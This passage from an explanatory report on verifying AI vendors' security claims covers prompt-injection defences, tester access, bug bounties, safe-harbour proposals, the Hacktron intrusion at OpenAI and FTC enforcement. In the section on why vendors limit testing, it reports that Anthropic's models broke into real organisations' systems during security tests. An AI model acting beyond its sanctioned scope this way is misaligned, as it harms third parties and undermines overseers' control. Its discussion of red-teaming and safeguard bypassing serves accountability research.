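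Such designs make some requests impossible. To carry out "Do what Anna asks in her email," the assistant must read the email before it can plan, so the email's contents determine what it does. Nasr and colleagues write that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness.

They did not include CaMeL or similar systems among their twelve defences. Five of them had helped write the paper that introduced CaMeL, so they were leaving out a design of their own, but their reason is sound. In most of their scenarios, such a system would have made its plan before it saw the attacker's text. The attack was therefore guaranteed to fail, and testing it would have added nothing to what was already clear from the design. They suggest testing these systems on tasks where the plan depends partly on what the agent reads, so that the attack is not guaranteed to fail.

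## Who may test, and what happens when a claim fails

Who runs a test affects which flaws can be found and whether anyone outside the company being tested learns of them. Meta invited Trail of Bits to examine its private inference system before launch. Dragos tested inference providers without an invitation, so it was limited to what it could learn by sending prompts and waiting.

### Five kinds of tester

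| Tester | Access | Independence | Incentive | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own team | Code, servers and logs | None | Find flaws before outsiders do, without delaying the launch | Only what the employer approves |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract grants, often including code | Limited, because the vendor chooses and pays | Protect a reputation for thoroughness, but also win the next contract | Only what the contract allows |
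| Bounty hunter | Usually the public product | Free to choose methods, within a scope the vendor sets | Find flaws that pay | Often only with the vendor's consent |
| Independent researcher | The public product, or a model with downloadable weights | High, unless a competitor pays | Publish, and sometimes sell a security product | High, at the risk of a ban or a lawsuit |
| Customer | Its own account and data | High, though changing suppliers may be costly | Protect its own data | Depends on the contract |

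Testers with the most access are usually the least independent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes solid academic agreement that deeper access to models and organisations lets outsiders examine them more thoroughly. But vendors can choose who gets that access. OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers and decides which of them to commission, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

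Bounties attract people the vendor would never have thought to hire. OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with bonuses. Separate bonus pools reward testing of newly launched features, where flaws are likely and few people have looked.

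A bounty programme is still poor evidence that a product is secure, because it pays hunters for the flaws they find and does not record the hours they spend finding nothing. If a vendor reports that nobody claimed its top reward last year, a buyer cannot tell how many experts tried, if any.

### What a certificate examines

Vendors often answer questions about security with a certificate or an auditor's report. The most common in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control might be a rule that engineers must switch off detailed logging within a day of finding a fault. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether the company followed them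 over a period, typically several months.

The auditor usually checks a sample. Suppose Larch, the invented vendor from the earlier example, recorded 400 logging changes in a year, and the auditor examines 25 and finds that engineers reversed every one on time. That is fair evidence that the rule works for recorded changes, but weak evidence about changes that nobody recorded. Security is the only part that every SOC 2 report must cover. Confidentiality and privacy are optional, so a buyer who cares about prompts should check which criteria the report includes.

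ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for management systems. To be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, a company has to assess the risks to its information, choose controls, assign responsibility for them and review the results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar approach to developing and using AI. Both standards allow a company to accept a risk it has assessed, so a vendor could record that its assistant remains open to prompt injection, have a manager accept the risk, and still be certified.

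None of the three documents shows that attacks fail. An auditor may confirm that the vendor commissioned a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) without requiring that the attempt failed. The documents do show that someone is responsible for security and that the company has a procedure for incidents. A buyer who wants to know about attacks should ask for the penetration test results.

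### Obstacles to testing from outside

Outsiders may have to break a vendor's rules to test its claims. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of the research that exposes flaws in models, including attempts to bypass safeguards. The companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

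Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars. Their evidence comes from their own circle, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people whom the rules deterred from starting.

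A ban can do more damage than a lawsuit, because researchers need the same accounts for their other work. The risk of a ban pushes researchers towards models with downloadable weights, which they can test on their own computers. Products whose makers keep the weights secret then receive less scrutiny.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation, and serious violations are crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to a cleverly worded prompt, but testers still face a real legal threat. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence.

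Testers who accept a bounty may also give up control over what they publish. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving $2,000 from OpenAI for reporting a ChatGPT flaw. The company had not approved publication, and it allowed only the statement that Uzonyi had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". A vendor may need time to finish a repair, but if the restriction has no end date, customers may never learn what failed.

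Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using vendors' programming interfaces (APIs), which are easier to automate than a chat page. But *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on consumer health chatbots, warns that such tests may miss behaviour that depends on the account's memory, cookies or safeguards found only in the consumer product.

### The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer two, one legal and one technical. A company offering the legal safe harbour would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any conflicting terms of service. A company offering the technical safe harbour would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researchers'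 accounts, let them appeal, and restore any account it had closed by mistake.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the policy, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone else's data, they would have to stop, report it at once, and delete their copies.

Under the proposal, protection depends on what people did, which they would have to justify afterwards, so criminals who stole data could not gain protection by calling themselves researchers. The company could not have the final say on what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that right in their existing policies, which left researchers dependent on the goodwill of the company they were criticising.

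Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because a researcher's prompts can look the same as an attacker's to an abuse filter. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or that an independent body could review suspensions afterwards. Reviewing suspensions afterwards is better for testing a promise about storage. Such tests can use planted secrets, and advance approval would spoil them by showing the vendor which accounts to treat carefully.

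A company can waive only its own legal claims against a tester. It cannot protect anyone from prosecution, and GitHub tells participants in its bounty programme that it "cannot bind any third party". This is a serious gap when a prompt may pass through five companies, because the other four could still sue.

### What has changed since

OpenAI extended its protection to some model safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reports that none of the seven developers they examined offered comprehensive protection. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty programme for safety risks that are not conventional security flaws (Pinkston, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting AI Agent Vulnerabilities*).

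In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if a third party does. According to HackerOne's *Safe harbor*, each company still lists what its programme covers, so adopting the safe harbour does not open more systems to testing.

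*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that testers be protected from both lawsuits and account bans. It notes that vendors can publish permission to test and promise not to retaliate without waiting for legislation. In June 2026, however, *Testing the Black Box* found that there was still no reliable way to get permission for public-interest tests of consumer chatbots. It compared this to the position of security researchers before safe harbours became common.

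Governments have moved more slowly. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the proposal to the federal government. Later that year, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety research from section 1201. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption would not change.

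The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent outside evaluation of the most advanced models, according to *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The code is voluntary. Its evaluation requirement concerns large-scale "systemic" risks, so a signatory could comply fully without letting anyone check whether it stores prompts.

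### Why vendors limit testing

Vendors have good reasons for some of their restrictions. A test on a live service can expose real customers' data or interrupt their work, and even a professional test can escape its boundaries. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into systems at three real organisations during security tests. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion.

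Publishing a working attack text carries a different risk, because anyone can copy it and a prompt injection flaw may take months to fix. Anthropic asks researchers to give notice before disclosing a flaw, and says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Researchers can tell the public about a failure without providing the means to repeat it, as Adversa did when it disclosed the Grok flaw but withheld its attack text.

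These reasons justify rules about what testers may touch and when they may publish, but not a general ban on testing. Planting a fake password in one's own prompt harms no other customer, and the terms of service will not deter a criminal.

### The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, gained access to OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through them, to the company's private source code. They published their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), on 13 September. CBS News published *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) nine days later.

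They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software and servers from another company, Discourse. A flaw in an image-processing library gave them control of the forum. A second flaw, in how OpenAI's login system connected the forum to its other products, then exposed the accounts of people who signed in there. According to the researchers, an attacker could have taken over the ChatGPT account of any user who logged in to the forum, along with any email or other services connected to it. The researchers had started looking only two days earlier, with help from Anthropic's Claude.

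| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron takes control of the forum |
| 08:00–10:00 | It reports the problem through OpenAI's bounty programme |
| 13:30–15:30 | It uses an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's private code, adds this to its report and stops testing |
| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes a security notice, having prepared its own fix |
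| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 |

OpenAI's bounty programme did not authorise the attack on the forum. When it paid, OpenAI said that its rules explicitly excluded the forum and that the award recognised the flaw in OpenAI's own systems, "not the actions against Discourse". Hacktron reported the library flaw through Discourse's bounty programme only after the break-in.

Hacktron handled the disclosure well, reporting the problem within hours and publishing only after both companies had repaired their systems. Its decision to continue after the first report is harder to defend. Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues proposed, researchers who reach other people's data should stop and report, but Hacktron entered an employee's account several hours after reporting. It says it chose the harmless code change to prove its access without reading anything sensitive. The change left little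 room to dispute that access, but a court might still have considered Hacktron's actions an intrusion.

A tester who obeyed the rules would not have found this route. Excluding the forum was reasonable, since OpenAI could not give permission to attack Discourse's servers, but attackers do not respect such exclusions. The vendor can fix this by getting its suppliers' consent and having somebody test the connection between them. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, announcing on 6 November that Hacktron would test its links to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). It had announced a similar exercise with another firm, Cathedral, on 2 November.

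The reward was small for this kind of access. OpenAI's new rates also apply to awards made in the 30 days before they were announced, but Hacktron was paid in September, too early to qualify.

### The law on claims without evidence

If a test shows that a claim is false, the vendor may have broken a contract or advertising law. Contracts often protect buyers less than they expect. CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's terms disclaim all warranties in areas including security and privacy. Many software contracts also contain an "entire agreement" clause, which excludes statements on the vendor's website from the deal.

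In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a seller needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This applies to a claim like "we never store your prompts" but not to one like "the friendliest chatbot", which isn't objective.

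A vendor must have evidence for a claim before it makes the claim, and how much it needs depends on what it says. If it advertises that "independent tests show our filter stops 99 percent of attacks", it must have such tests. If it mentions no particular evidence, the FTC considers the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable.

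This rule helps with the problem Herley identified, that observation can never confirm security. The FTC can act without finding a successful attack if the seller lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. A reasonable basis is less than certainty, so the rule still allows some confident statements. But it is hard to imagine what evidence could support a promise to stop every attack.

### Zoom, Evolv and IntelliVision

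In November 2020, the FTC accused the video-meeting company Zoom of misleading users since at least 2016. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which lets only the participants read the content. According to the FTC's complaint, Zoom kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. It had also promised 256-bit encryption but used a weaker form, as researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had shown that April. Zoom said it encrypted recordings as soon as a meeting ended, but it allegedly kept some unencrypted for up to 60 days. The settlement required a security programme with an independent assessment every two years.

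Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons at the entrances of schools and other buildings. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. When staff raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. As with the prompt injection filters, the detection rate and the false alarm rate each mean little without the other. The settlement gave certain schools the right to cancel their contracts.

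The case against IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, involved the claims closest to the absolute ones AI vendors make. The company had said that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video, and that the software had no racial or gender bias. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either statement. IntelliVision also claimed it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the images came from about 100,000 people. Under the settlement, the company must have competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims, and must record the dates, methods and results.

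All three companies settled without paying the FTC a fine, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the settlement order. Private lawsuits can cost more. In 2021, Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to users who had sued over its encryption claims and other privacy issues.

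In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has not accused either company of making a false claim.

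### The British rule

British advertisers must also hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, including on their own websites, under rule 3.7 of the advertising industry's code. Anyone can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority, which then asks the advertiser for the evidence. This is an easier route than the FTC for an individual customer who doubts a single sentence. But the authority cannot impose fines, and its usual remedy is to have the advertisement changed or withdrawn.

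The Competition and Markets Authority has stronger powers. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide for itself whether a company misled consumers and to fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Those powers protect consumers, so a law firm that bought an AI service because of a false promise would have to rely on its contract or on separate rules about misleading business advertising.

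### What a buyer can ask for

Regulators act after the damage is done, often years later. A business buyer can get better protection by putting the vendor's claim and the means of checking it in the contract.

| Request | Wording that Larch could accept |
|---|---|
| A bounded claim | "One hour after Larch answers a zero-retention request, neither Larch nor any company to which it forwarded the request has a readable copy." |
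| Test reports | "Larch will give the customer every outside test report on this claim, including the dates, product version, hours spent, number of trials and routes left untested." |
| The right to test | "The customer may plant secrets in its own prompts, and may publish the results 90 days after reporting them to Larch." |
| Retesting | "Larch will have the test repeated within 30 days of any change to its logging, filters, model or subcontractors." |
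| Notice of incidents | "Larch will tell the customer within 72 hours of learning that someone may have read its prompts, even without proof that anyone did." |

The words "every outside test report" mean that Larch can't commission five tests and show only the best report. The notice clause covers exposure as well as proven theft because an intruder who watches requests as they pass may leave no evidence of which ones they read.

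The subcontractors must also agree to testing, or the customer may end up in Hacktron's position. The contract should state what happens if a test refutes the claim. At a minimum, the customer should be able to end the contract and get its money back, an option that some of Evolv's school customers got only through the FTC.

A small customer can't negotiate such terms with a large vendor, but it can still ask the questions, keep a dated copy of the vendor's claims, and buy through an intermediary that tests its suppliers, as OpenRouter now plans to do. The easiest precaution is to leave out of the prompt anything that would cause serious harm if the claim were false.

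### Whether publishing limits penalises honest vendors

Vendors object that such openness costs them sales. Suppose Larch publishes that its tests could not rule out leaks in up to 1.25 percent of prompts, and a rival that has never tested anything advertises that it "never stores your data". A hurried buyer will choose the rival. Vendors that test thoroughly can fare even worse, because a careful audit produces a long list of flaws, as Meta's did, while a company that commissions no audit has no list to publish.

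The objection is right about voluntary disclosure. If only careful vendors publish their limits, they alone are at a disadvantage, and some will stop publishing. That is a reason to ask every vendor for the same information. A business buyer can send all bidders the same five requests and treat a missing test report as worse than one with an unflattering number. Larch's 1.25 percent then counts in its favour because the rival has no figure.

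Consumers can't run a tender, so they depend more on regulators to deter unsupported promises by penalizing them. So far, enforcement has been too slow to do this reliably. According to the FTC, Zoom had been making its encryption claims for at least four years before the agency acted.
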